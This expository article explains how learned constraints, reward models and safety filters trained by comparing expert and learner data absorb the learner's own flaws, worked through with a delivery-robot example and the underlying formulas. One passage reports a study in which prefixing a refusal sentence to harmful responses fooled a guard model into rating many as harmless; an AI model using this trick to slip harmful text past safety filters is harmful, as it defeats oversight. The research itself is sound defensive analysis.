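# Learned constraints that encode the learner's own failures

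## What a learned constraint is and how it can go wrong

A learned constraint is a rule about what a machine must not do, which its builders derive from examples of behaviour instead of writing by hand. The usual method compares examples from someone who follows the rule, such as a careful human driver, with examples from a program still in training, which may break it. An algorithm then marks as forbidden whatever the program does that the person does not. Robotics researchers call this inverse constraint learning (ICL) or inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Imitation learning, language model training and the filters that screen language models' output use similar methods.

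A careful driver and a half-trained program differ in many ways, and only some of them involve the rule. The program may steer badly, or its recordings may come from a different camera. The comparison picks up these differences too, so the learned constraint can forbid bad steering while still allowing the dangerous behavior.

### Why anyone learns a constraint

Many rules that people follow easily are hard to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of making toast in someone else's kitchen. A friend who comes over to do this already knows not to break the plates. A household robot lacks that background knowledge, so its owner would have to spell the rule out. A limit on the torque in the robot's joints is easy to program, but a rule against breaking plates is much harder to express mathematically,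 and the owner may well forget to mention it.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) mentions another example, an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes merging onto a highway, where a small gap between cars is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather but dangerous at speed in the rain. Most drivers judge the gap about right, though few could state a formula for it.

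A builder could instead add the rule to the machine's objective as a penalty, but a machine that maximises its score will break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a requirement like not hitting pedestrians is more natural as a hard limit. A separate constraint can also carry over from job to job, since the machine should avoid breaking plates both when cooking and when washing up. In the approach of Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the designer specifies what the machine should do, which is often easy, and the machine learns what not to do from demonstrations.

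### The vocabulary, at a driving school

A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness in it, that chooses an action in each situation, or state. A driving instructor's habits at the wheel are one example. The reward is a number that scores how well the task is going, such as the minutes saved on a trip. A constraint is a rule, often a function of state and action, that forbids certain behaviour whatever reward it earns. For example, a driver must not drive on the pavement, however late the passenger is. Some versions allow a small budget of violations, and a budget of zero makes the prohibition absolute. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task, such as the dashcam log of one trip.

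The expert, here the instructor, is the person, machine or model whose behaviour is assumed to respect the constraint. This is an assumption about the data, and it doesn't require the expert to be the best driver. The learner, here the pupil, is the policy in training, whose behaviour the algorithm compares with the expert's.

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Someone who watched short clips from the car, with the driver out of frame, could learn to do the same for an expert driver and a pupil. After a few hundred clips they would guess well, largely from stalled engines and crunching gears, neither of which is illegal. The pupil's clips are the negatives, the examples a classifier receives as the bad or non-expert class, but most of them show legal driving. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations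 via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, therefore treat the learner's data as an unlabelled mixture of permitted and forbidden states rather than as uniformly bad.

Demonstrations also don't show why a limit exists. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the driver stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit and below 4 m/s² because the engine can do no more. They count both as constraints, and both look the same in the recordings, as states or actions that never occur. A driver who never turns into some street because she has no errand there leaves the same kind of gap, but that gap is not a constraint.

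### A delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels around one floor of an office building. Most of the area is open floor. At one point the floor ends at a stair edge, which is off limits because the robot would fall. The robot may drive on the narrow strips along the walls, though a good driver has little reason to and a clumsy robot scrapes along them constantly. It may also use a side corridor, but hardly any delivery requires it.

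The true boundary between what is forbidden and what is allowed runs only along the stair edge, but nobody has told the robot this. Its builders have a person steer it by remote control for a few days and keep the logs as demonstrations. Then they have a half-trained policy make the same deliveries in a simulator, so that nothing breaks, and compare its runs with the demonstrations.

For each patch of floor, the comparison shows which of the two drivers goes there. Both cross the open floor, so it stays allowed. Only the robot rolls over the stair edge, so the comparison correctly marks the edge as forbidden. Along the walls, the person almost never appears, because careful people keep to the middle, while the robot is there constantly because it steers badly. This looks the same in the data as the stair edge, so the comparison forbids the walls too. It may even forbid them more firmly than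 the stairs, if the robot spends more time scraping walls than falling. The strips along the walls are now a false constraint, meaning allowed behaviour that a learned constraint forbids, and a robot that obeys it can't pull up at an office door or move aside for a wheelchair.

The original idea behind constraint inference offers some protection against this. Kim and colleagues want to forbid behaviour that would have earned the expert a high reward but that the expert avoided. In a cartoon that Anwar and colleagues use, two bridges lead to a goal, and a lion sits on the shorter one. The simulator has no lion, so a learner in it takes the short bridge. The expert takes the longer one, and the reward the expert gives up is evidence that something is wrong with the short bridge. This standard would not forbid scraping along a wall, because scraping earns nothing and the person gave up no reward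 by avoiding it.

But this protection depends on the learner collecting high reward, so that its departures from the expert are tempting shortcuts and not mistakes. Qadri and colleagues note that one can carry out the constraint step by training a classifier to separate the states and actions that the learner visits from those in the demonstrations. Each visit is labeled with who made it, but the classifier has no separate input for why. Peng and Billard ran into the consequence when they shortened each round of policy training to save time. Occasionally this produced a very poor policy, which led to a poor and usually redundant constraint, and then to an even worse policy. They responded with a filter that keeps only the learner trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstrations.

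The side corridor is a different problem, because the comparison bans it even though neither the person nor the robot has driven badly. The person never goes there and the robot sometimes does. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a six-by-six grid with water tiles as the true constraint. Given ten paths from a simulated walker who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks, the algorithm correctly marked the water, but also marked several dry tiles that neither walker had any reason to visit. This is a single small grid, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. Without a demonstration in the corridor, the data cannot show whether it is forbidden or just not needed. A more skilful learner would help with the walls, but for the corridor the builders need more varied demonstrations or some prior reason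 to keep the constraint small.

### Four places where the comparison occurs

In constraint inference, the expert is whoever gives the demonstrations, and the learner is a policy that maximises a known reward while satisfying the current estimate of the constraint.

In imitation learning, the expert is again the demonstrator, and the learner is the policy that tries to copy it, with the discriminator's output as its reward. The discriminator does not explicitly ban any behavior, but a low score still steers the learner away from it. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that these discriminators tend to pick up visual features that merely happen to accompany the expert's recordings.

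A reward model scores a language model's answers. It is learned from comparisons in which the preferred answer takes the role of the expert and the rejected answer takes the role of the learner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy that comes from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. Sometimes two separate models fill the two roles. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studies a recipe that trains directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. A larger language model writes every preferred answer and a smaller one writes every rejected answer, so any formatting habit that only the larger model has predicts which answer is labeled preferred, regardless of quality.

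Safety filters, or guard models, are classifiers that label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. The source of the harmless training examples corresponds to the expert, and the source of the harmful ones to the learner. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), builders often take the harmless responses from a model with safety training, which tends to refuse bad requests, and the harmful responses from a model without it.

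"Learner" applies more loosely in the last two cases, since the rejected or harmful text need not come from the model being trained. But the structure is the same in that the data comes from two sources, each source gets its own label, and the classifier can use any difference between the sources to predict the label.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced GAIL, which trains a policy against a discriminator. In 2019, Scobee and Sastry treated constraint inference as a maximum-likelihood search for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable, in worlds with a finite list of states. Neural versions followed from 2021, when Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network, which extended the method to continuous and high-dimensional control. Negative examples are still hard to obtain. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning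 Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that even methods that work from fixed recordings have needed data from policies that may violate the constraint, and such data can be dangerous to collect on a real machine. They generate the negatives from a learned model instead.

### Two errors

A learned constraint can err by forbidding what is allowed or by allowing what is forbidden. In work on safety filters, such as *GLiGuard* (2026), a flagged safe prompt is a false positive, and a missed unsafe prompt is a false negative. Usage varies across fields. In Scobee and Sastry's paper, the "false positive rate" is the share of inferred constraints that are not real, whereas the usual statistical definition is the share of all allowed cases that get flagged. An algorithm that infers one correct constraint and misses nine others has a false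 positive rate of zero on their measure.

Both errors can occur in one result. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, divided the floor into one-foot squares and ran their algorithm on the paths. It found the obstacle but left some of its squares unmarked, and it marked three squares where nothing stood. The omissions did little harm because the marked squares already made paths through the unmarked ones unlikely. A more permissive threshold would have caught more of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more empty squares. Any detector has this trade-off, and its builder can choose the balance by setting the threshold.

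A worse problem is an artifact, which is a feature that separates the two sets of examples but has no part in what makes behaviour forbidden. Suppose the person steers the delivery robot during office hours with the lights on, and the half-trained policy runs at night. The brightness of the camera image then separates the two sets perfectly. A discriminator that relies on brightness classifies crossing the open floor after dark as forbidden and rolling over the stair edge at noon as allowed. No threshold on brightness fixes either mistake, because brightness doesn't determine whether the behaviour is forbidden.

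Text filters make errors in both directions. *GLiGuard*'s false positives include harmless prompts that use words like "charge" or "punish" figuratively. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the same reliance on keywords as one reason filters block requests from teachers and journalists, and counters it with pairs of prompts that share alarming words but differ in intent.

Feng and colleagues found an artifact in WildGuardMix, a public training set for filters, that lets harmful text through. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in the set are labeled "unharmful", so refusal wording perfectly predicts the label in that part of the data. The researchers then added the sentence "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of 282 harmful responses. A filter trained on WildGuardMix switched its verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of them. Three control sentences, one of them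 about the capital of France, changed the verdict on 0.7% combined.

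## What a classifier learns by comparing expert and learner

The same calculation explains why a refusal sentence changed a safety filter's verdict and why a delivery robot wrongly avoids a wall. A classifier trained on examples from two sources estimates how much more often each example comes from one source than the other. For an ideal classifier, this estimate has an exact formula.

### The ideal classifier

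Suppose the builders take equal numbers of examples from the expert and the learner. They train a classifier to output, for each state s, the probability p(s) that the example came from the learner. Write E(s) and L(s) for the visitation frequencies, the shares of their time that the expert and the learner spend in s. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, scores the classifier log p(s) on a learner example and log(1 − p(s)) on an expert example. Up to a constant factor, state s then contributes on average

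L(s) log p(s) + E(s) log(1 − p(s)).

An ideal classifier can choose p(s) freely in every state, so it can maximise this expression one state at a time. The derivative with respect to p(s) is L(s)/p(s) − E(s)/(1 − p(s)), which is zero when

p(s) = L(s) / (L(s) + E(s)).

The logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), is then the logarithm of the density ratio, log(L(s)/E(s)). A neural network usually computes the logit and then converts it into a probability.

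The result is standard. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) derives it for image generators, with real images in place of the expert's data and generated images in place of the learner's. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) derives it for imitation. Both papers label the classes the other way round, so a high score means "expert". Qadri and colleagues use the learner-over-expert ratio for constraints. The same ratio appears when the two sources are a stronger and a weaker language model.

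The formula uses only L and E, which measure how often the learner and the expert went to each place. It has no term for whether going there was allowed. Danger can affect the score by changing one of those frequencies, but so can bad steering or a habit of keeping to the left.

If the training data has three learner examples for every expert example, every logit rises by log 3, and a state that both drivers visit equally often scores 0.75 instead of 0.5. A builder who pools learner data from several rounds therefore has to reweight it or move the threshold.

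In states the learner visits but the expert never does, p is 1 and the logit is infinite. Qadri and colleagues rely on this in their proof, which counts a state as unsafe exactly when its logit is infinite. In states neither visits, the formula gives 0/0. The tutorial notes that such points have "undefined behavior" because they never appear in the training data. A neural network still outputs a number there, but it depends on what the network learned about other states.

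### The delivery robot in numbers

The formula also holds when a builder divides the space into cells and counts the samples in each. *Generative Adversarial Network for Probabilistic Forecast of Random Dynamical System* (2021) works out this version and finds that each cell's score depends only on the relative frequency of the two kinds of sample in it. The office floor from the previous section divides naturally into four cells: the open floor, the stair edge, the strips along the walls and the side corridor.

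The frequencies below are invented. This time the person spends 1% of the driving time in the corridor. The clumsy learner is the half-trained policy. The skilled learner steers as well as the person, but nothing in its simulator stops it from cutting across the stair edge. The fenced learner is the clumsy one after an earlier round of training has put the stairs off limits. Each learner's share of time comes first, with the ideal classifier's output in brackets.

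| Place | Expert | Clumsy learner | Skilled learner | Fenced learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor | 0.94 | 0.60 (0.39) | 0.80 (0.46) | 0.70 (0.43) |
| Stair edge | 0 | 0.10 (1.00) | 0.14 (1.00) | 0 (undefined) |
| Walls | 0.05 | 0.25 (0.83) | 0.05 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.83) |
| Corridor | 0.01 | 0.05 (0.83) | 0.01 (0.50) | 0.05 (0.83) |

Suppose the builders forbid every place that scores above 0.7, which means the learner's share of time there is more than 7/3 times the expert's. With the clumsy learner, they correctly forbid the stair edge but wrongly forbid the walls and the corridor. With the skilled learner and the same expert data, they forbid only the stair edge.

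The fenced learner gives the worst result. Neither driver goes near the stairs, so comparing them provides no evidence about the stairs, but it still leads the classifier to forbid the walls and the corridor, which are both false constraints. A classifier trained from scratch on this comparison could therefore fail to learn that the stairs are forbidden, which is the only real constraint.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves only the stair edge, even with the clumsy learner, but this works only because the person never spends time at the edge. If the person lets a wheel slip over the edge 2% of the time, the clumsy learner's score there falls to 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. The walls have the same score, so no threshold can separate the two. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has a similar weakness, since it can only infer a constraint that every demonstration respects.

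Some methods use a difference instead of a ratio. In Kim and colleagues' procedure, which *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts, the constraint is a cost function that makes the learner's total cost exceed the expert's by as much as possible. Each state is therefore weighted by L(s) − E(s), which for the clumsy learner is 0.20 at the walls, 0.10 at the stair edge and 0.04 in the corridor. With a quadratic penalty to keep the costs small, the best cost function is proportional to these differences, so it assigns twice as much cost to touching a wall as to driving over the stairs.

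### From "the expert did not do it" to "it is forbidden"

The skilled learner gives the right answer because of an argument about the expert, and the classifier contains no part of that argument. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, set it out for routes. If a demonstration is the cheapest safe way to do a task, then any cheaper route that respects the known limits must break an unknown one. For a single piece of behaviour that the expert avoided, the argument has four premises:

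1. The reward is known.
2. The expert pursues that reward well.
3. The behaviour would have earned more than what the expert did.
4. Only a prohibition explains why the expert left it out.

Therefore the behaviour is forbidden.

All four conditions hold at the stair edge. The reward is for short delivery times, the person drives efficiently, a robot that could cross the stairwell without falling would save time, and nothing other than the risk of falling explains the detour.

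The third premise fails at the walls because scraping along them earns nothing, so the omission needs no special explanation. The premise also fails for the corridor, which is the long way round for nearly every parcel.

The classifier cannot detect the learner's failure, because its only evidence that a behavior would have earned more reward is that the learner did it. That inference is reasonable for a skilled learner but not for one that is bad at the task. Peng and Billard's reward filter is meant to check whether the learner did earn more, but only for whole runs at a time.

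That premise rules out many candidate constraints. Chou and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where there are 2^25 possible sets of forbidden squares. Four safe demonstrations alone left 256 candidates. When they also listed every more efficient route to the goal and required each one to contain at least one forbidden square, only 3 candidates remained. No task on that grid could separate those three, because any more efficient route that passes through one of the two squares still in doubt also passes through the other.

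A real prohibition can also go undetected because there is little reason to break it. One of Scobee and Sastry's grids bans diagonal moves up and to the left, while the goal lies to the right of the start. Their algorithm doesn't find this ban because an efficient walker would almost never make such a move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations is little evidence of a ban.

The other premises can fail too. If the expert is slow, a faster route may be legal. Chou and colleagues handle this by assuming a limit on the expert's inefficiency. If a person takes 60 seconds for a delivery and is at most 20% slower than the best safe driver, only routes under 50 seconds are certain to break a rule. For human drivers in a simulator, they treated a route as certainly unsafe if its cost was below 90% of the demonstration's. Above that, the probability that it was unsafe fell linearly, reaching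 zero at the demonstration's own cost. The recovered constraint had a higher error than in any of their other experiments, as they had expected, because some routes would get the wrong label.

Zhang and colleagues build the missing premise into the data by using a learned model to generate negatives that are close to the demonstrations but would earn more reward. The method still needs demonstrations that no small, safe change could improve and, in its main form, a known reward.

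The premise that only a prohibition explains the omission is the hardest to check. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations, so researchers look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely. Preferring the smallest set is a sensible convention, but it provides no evidence that those constraints are the true ones.

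Even when all four premises hold, they imply only that a higher-reward route contains something forbidden, not where on the route it is. Chou and colleagues narrow this down by changing one point of the demonstration at a time, so that only the new point can be forbidden. A classifier that compares visitation frequencies doesn't isolate points this way, so it flags every state that the learner passes through more often than the expert, including the harmless stretch of floor on the way to the stairs.

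### Where the differences come from

Lack of skill is only one reason L and E may differ, and different reasons need different remedies. Training can, in principle, improve skill, and comparing the clumsy learner with the skilled one shows how much the constraint improves as a result.

Random exploration can remain even after the learner is skilled. Many training methods give the learner a small reward for unpredictable behaviour, called an entropy bonus, so that it keeps trying new things. Kim and colleagues observe that such a learner has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. Training then favours a constraint that forbids every state the expert did not visit, including harmless ones.

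If the skilled robot spends 10% of its time in a place chosen at random from the four, its share of time in the corridor rises from 0.01 to 0.034. The classifier's output there rises from 0.50 to 0.77, which is above the threshold, while its output at the walls reaches only 0.58. Exploration does the most damage in places the expert rarely visits, because a small absolute increase in the robot's time there is a large relative increase.

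Yet Qadri and colleagues' proof also depends on exploration, because the learner must visit every state for every unsafe state to receive an infinite logit. They avoid the false flags by assuming that the expert maximises the same mixture of reward and entropy and therefore visits every safe state at least occasionally. Their experts were trained policies, which can roughly meet this assumption, but a person with a remote control has no reason to visit every part of the building.

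Recording conditions can also affect the score, even though they have nothing to do with how anyone drives. If the classifier's input is a camera image, it includes the lighting as well as the place, and the ratio for both together is the ratio for the place times the ratio for the lighting in that place. Suppose the skilled robot does half its driving at night and the person only 5%. Open floor that scores 0.31 by day then scores 0.89 at night and is forbidden.

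Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, divide a classifier's input into features that matter for the task and artifacts. They worry that the classifier will estimate the ratio from whichever kind is easier to use. Their example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A camera operator who reframed the picture to raise this classifier's score might end up pointing the camera at a part of the scene with no animal in it. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) describes the extreme case for imitation, where the discriminator trivially separates expert data from learner data and the learner gets a low reward whatever it does.

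Too few demonstrations can produce false constraints even when both drivers behave identically. The person spends 1% of the time in the corridor, so 100 independent snapshots of the person's driving have a 37% chance of missing it entirely. If they do, the measured E is zero. Simulated learner data are plentiful, so the measured L stays close to 0.01, and the corridor scores 1. Successive frames of one trip are far from independent, so a log with thousands of frames may be no more informative than 100 independent snapshots.

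The problem grows with the number of measurements that describe a state, because the same demonstrations then have to cover far more cells. *Generative Adversarial Network for Probabilistic Forecast of Random Dynamical System* notes that, in general, a discriminator's score at a point depends on how much data lies nearby, and that nearby data is scarce when there are many dimensions.

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018), researchers trained a discriminator on one set of expert runs and then tested it on new runs by the same expert. Ideally it would reject half of them, no better than chance. Rejecting more than half means that it has memorised the particular demonstrations it trained on. More training data sharply reduced the excess in both games they tried. A compact description of the screen helped even more in the racing game Enduro, where it gave fewer false rejections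 with 1,024 frames than raw images did with about sixteen times as many.

In constraint learning, the variety of the demonstrations matters as well as their number. Kim and colleagues built a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, which could pass through the walls but received a penalty for doing so. They tried to learn the walls from experts heading for ten different goals. A constraint learned from one goal contained walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them, or taking their maximum, did not help. A single constraint trained on all ten sets of demonstrations came close to the real maze.

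### When the learner catches up

A defender of the comparison can answer that false flags are temporary. As the learner improves, L(s) approaches E(s), the ratio tends to 1, and the classifier's output tends to 0.5 everywhere. Chirra and colleagues cite a result that training converges to the point where learner and expert have the same visitation frequencies, provided the discriminator reaches its ideal form in every round. The skilled robot's scores of 0.50 at the walls and in the corridor illustrate this. The answer is a good one, because the robot's clumsiness in the first round need not matter if the builders wait for it to improve.

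A learner that fully matches the expert never drives over the stairs, so the score there becomes 0/0 and the true flag disappears along with the false ones. To keep the evidence about the stairs, Kim et al. and Qadri et al. fit the constraint to the learners from all rounds so far, but this also keeps the evidence from rounds in which the learner was clumsy.

If one round with the clumsy robot is averaged with one from a robot that drives exactly like the person, the stair edge still scores 1.00, as it should, but the walls and the corridor score 0.75 and stay forbidden. A second perfect round lowers them to 0.70, right at the threshold. A builder who stops early gets the false constraints, and stopping early is tempting because every round may require training a policy from scratch. Qadri and colleagues limited their experiments to about 200 tasks for this reason, and they attribute their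 classification errors to the resulting gaps in the expert's coverage.

The convergence result also assumes that the discriminator is based on the true frequencies. A discriminator trained on a finite set of demonstrations behaves differently late in training. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how, as the learner begins to succeed, success no longer distinguishes it from the expert, so the discriminator has to rely on peculiarities of the demonstrations that may have nothing to do with the task. If the learner is perfect, those peculiarities are the only differences left. Successful runs by the learner can then score as badly as failed ones.

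Some learners never reach the point where the ratio is 1. Their recordings may differ from the expert's in camera or time of day, which more practice will not change. A permanent entropy bonus keeps a learner's actions partly random, and a machine with a different body may be unable to move as the expert does. A safety filter is often trained on a fixed collection of bad examples, with no learner that could improve.

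A learner may also be better than its expert, since constraint inference doesn't require it to copy the expert. If the expert has never thought of a quick, harmless route past the copy room, a good learner will find it and use it constantly, and the classifier will learn to forbid it. This violates the assumption that the expert pursues the reward well. Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions to test the effect of imperfect demonstrations. They did not recover the exact constraint, but the policy they trained with the learned constraint earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

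A false constraint can also persist because the robot obeys it. If the expert visits the banned area, the comparison tends to correct the mistake. For example, a robot that obeys the ban on walls spends less time there than the expert does, so the score drops below 0.5 in a fresh comparison. But if the demonstrations happen to contain no visit to the corridor, a robot that obeys the ban produces no corridor data either, so later rounds cannot supply evidence that the corridor was allowed.

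Kim and colleagues would question whether this matters. They call exact recovery of the constraint a red herring on realistic problems, because it requires such strong assumptions. They prove the weaker result that, with enough rounds, their procedure finds a constraint under which the best policy earns at least as much as the expert and is about as safe. This is a fair standard for a builder who needs only one policy for one task. But the proof assumes that each round's learner is the best possible policy under the current constraint, which a clumsy learner is not. Kim and colleagues also warn that the guarantee for a single task does not extend to a new one.

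## Inferring a constraint from demonstrations, step by step

An ICL algorithm trains a policy and a constraint in turn:

1. Start with a constraint that forbids nothing.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
3. Adjust the constraint so that it penalises this policy's behaviour more than the expert's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy behaves like the expert or the computing budget runs out.

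In their survey, Liu and colleagues illustrate constraint inference on a grid. The first policy takes the straight path to the goal. The expert went another way, so the algorithm marks a stretch of the straight path as forbidden. The next policy takes the best remaining route, and the algorithm marks part of that route too. This repeats until the policy takes the expert's path.

In the office, the delivery robot would first cut across the stairwell, and the algorithm would correctly forbid the stair edge. In the second round, the robot might go past the copy room, a harmless route the person never thought of, and the algorithm would forbid that route too.

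### The game between policy and constraint

Kim and colleagues write the loop as a game. Let J(π, f) be the total of some quantity f that a policy π collects in an average run, so that J(π, r) is its total reward and J(π, c) its total penalty under a constraint c. Write π_E for the expert. The aim is a policy that earns as much as possible while no candidate constraint penalises it more than the expert:

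minimise J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) over π, subject to J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ≤ 0 for every candidate c.

Attaching a weight λ to the penalty turns this into a contest between two players:

max over c and λ > 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

The policy player picks π to collect reward and avoid penalties, while the constraint player picks c and λ to make the expert outperform π by as much as possible.

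Suppose the person's usual route earns 10 points per delivery, the copy-room route 11 and the stairwell 14. Without penalties, the robot takes the stairwell and leads the person by 4. A penalty of 4 on the stair edge removes that lead. The robot then switches to the copy room and leads by 1, so the constraint player penalises that too. Although both players have played perfectly, the game settles at a difference of zero with two bans, one of them false.

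### The likelihood version

Scobee and Sastry instead look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. They model an unconstrained expert as producing each run ξ with probability proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the run's total reward. Adding a constraint removes every run that violates it and scales up the probabilities of the remaining runs so that they sum to 1. For N independent demonstrations D, the probability under a constraint set C is the product of exp(R(ξ)) over the demonstrations, divided by Z(C)^N, where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all runs that C allows. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the best C makes Z(C) as small as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

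Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to the robot's driver taking the stairwell, 37% to the usual route and 3% to the side corridor, and every demonstration follows the usual route. Banning the stairwell raises the probability of the usual route to 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. Banning the corridor as well raises it to 100%. Banning something absent from the demonstrations never makes them less probable, and Scobee and Sastry point out that if every set of states and actions is a candidate, the best answer is always to forbid everything that the demonstrations lack.

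They avoid this by adding one ban at a time and stopping when the next one would improve the fit too little. They measure fit by KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. In this example, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the usual route. The stairwell ban lowers the divergence by 0.92 and the corridor ban by 0.08. With a threshold of 0.1, the value they chose for their main results, the algorithm bans the stairwell and stops.

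This method computes the model's behaviour exactly instead of training a learner, which is possible because the world has a finite list of states and known dynamics. The model can still behave clumsily, depending on a parameter β, which multiplies the reward inside the exponential and sets how strongly the model favours high-reward routes. Halving β changes the model's probabilities to 50% for the stairwell, 39% for the usual route and 11% for the corridor. Once the stairwell is banned, banning the corridor now improves the fit by 0.25, so the algorithm adds that ban too. A model that chooses more randomly than the real expert therefore leads to the same false constraint as a robot that steers badly.

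On a simulated nine-by-nine grid, Scobee and Sastry found that the share of false constraints rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the inferred constraints were false even though the fit to the demonstrations looked excellent, so a builder who checked only the fit would not notice the errors.

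Anwar and colleagues replace the list of bans with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number near 1 for allowed behaviour and near 0 for forbidden behaviour. They train it by following the gradient of the same likelihood, which is

(average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the learner's runs).

Each step raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. The learner's runs replace the exact calculation, which is no longer feasible in a continuous world. The formula is correct only if the learner has reached the distribution that the model assumes, in which each run's reward determines its probability. In practice, the runs come from a policy trained for a limited time, which may not have reached that distribution.

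The game and the likelihood therefore push the constraint in the same direction, but they treat the expert's lapses differently. Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to respect a ban, whereas Kim and colleagues' method compares average totals. Under the second method, an expert who occasionally violates a ban can still provide evidence for it, provided that the learner violates it more.

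### How a poor learner gets in

Step 2 is a full reinforcement learning problem that the loop has to solve again in every round. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the expert for 50 epochs and the learner for 10 epochs per round. They partly made up for this by starting each round's policy as an imitation of the demonstrations, which also makes the learner less likely to move in some peculiar way of its own. Anwar and colleagues save time by updating the constraint several times on runs from an older policy. They reweight those runs to resemble the current policy's, and stop updating when the two policies have drifted too far apart. In tests on a simulated running robot, both the reweighting and the early stop were important, because without them the constraint learns from an outdated policy.

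The entropy bonus encourages bans on every state the learner can reach, but removing it to avoid these false constraints would leave the likelihood formula without its justification. The formula's derivation assumes the distribution that an entropy-maximising policy produces.

Step 2 also needs a limit on how much penalty the learner may collect. Kim and colleagues set it to the expert's own penalty under the current constraint. Early on, the constraint may be nearly arbitrary and the expert's penalty under it very low. They found that such a strict limit can stop the policy from learning anything. A robot might stand still or circle by the charging station, and the next constraint update would then penalise standing still. They therefore add an allowance to the limit. It starts at 20 or 100, depending on the task, and shrinks to zero over the rounds. Anwar and colleagues have to allow a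 small budget because their network never outputs exactly 1, so no policy would meet a budget of zero.

In step 3, the constraint player in Kim and colleagues' theory maximises the average of J(π_j, c) − J(π_E, c) over all learners π_j so far, minus a regularisation term that keeps c moderate. Their code more simply trains a network by least squares to output 1 on the learner's states and −1 on the expert's. The best possible output in a state is (L − E)/(L + E), where L and E are the learner's and the expert's visitation frequencies. This is the ratio classifier on a different scale, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes the step as training a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart. When Kim and colleagues map the constraint, they count a place as forbidden if the output exceeds 0.5. For an ideal network,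 that happens wherever the learner goes more than three times as often as the expert. The clumsy delivery robot spent five times as long along the walls as the person did, so the walls would count as forbidden.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues noticed in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) that step 3 slows down when some of the learner's runs already resemble the expert's, because the update then pushes the penalty on the same states both up and down. They give more weight to the runs that look least like the expert's. This protects good behaviour from penalties, but a run can differ from the expert's for any reason, so the worst driving gets the most influence. The reweighting improved results only slightly in their own tests.

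The kind of function the builders allow for c determines how much of the learner's own failures the constraint can encode. If c can depend only on speed, it cannot encode the learner's habit of hugging walls. A neural network that takes the whole state as input can encode that habit, and with few demonstrations it can also memorise where the expert happened to go. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the objective that pushes the network towards "allowed" everywhere, so that a ban is worthwhile only if it improves the rest of the objective by more than the added term penalises it.

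### What the guarantee needs from the learner

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one round of the loop produces a constraint under which the best policy π satisfies

J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r).

Here c* is the true constraint and T is the length of a run. The number ε̄ is how much worse, per time step, the sequence of constraints did than the best single constraint in hindsight. With a suitable update rule, it tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. So the policy is about as safe as the expert and earns at least as much.

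The reward half of the proof follows from setting the penalty limit equal to the expert's own penalty. The expert's policy then always meets the limit, so the best policy that meets it must earn at least as much reward as the expert. The safety half assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, so the best constraint in hindsight separates the learners from the expert at least as well as the true one does. It also relies on each learner having stayed within the limit under the constraint it trained on.

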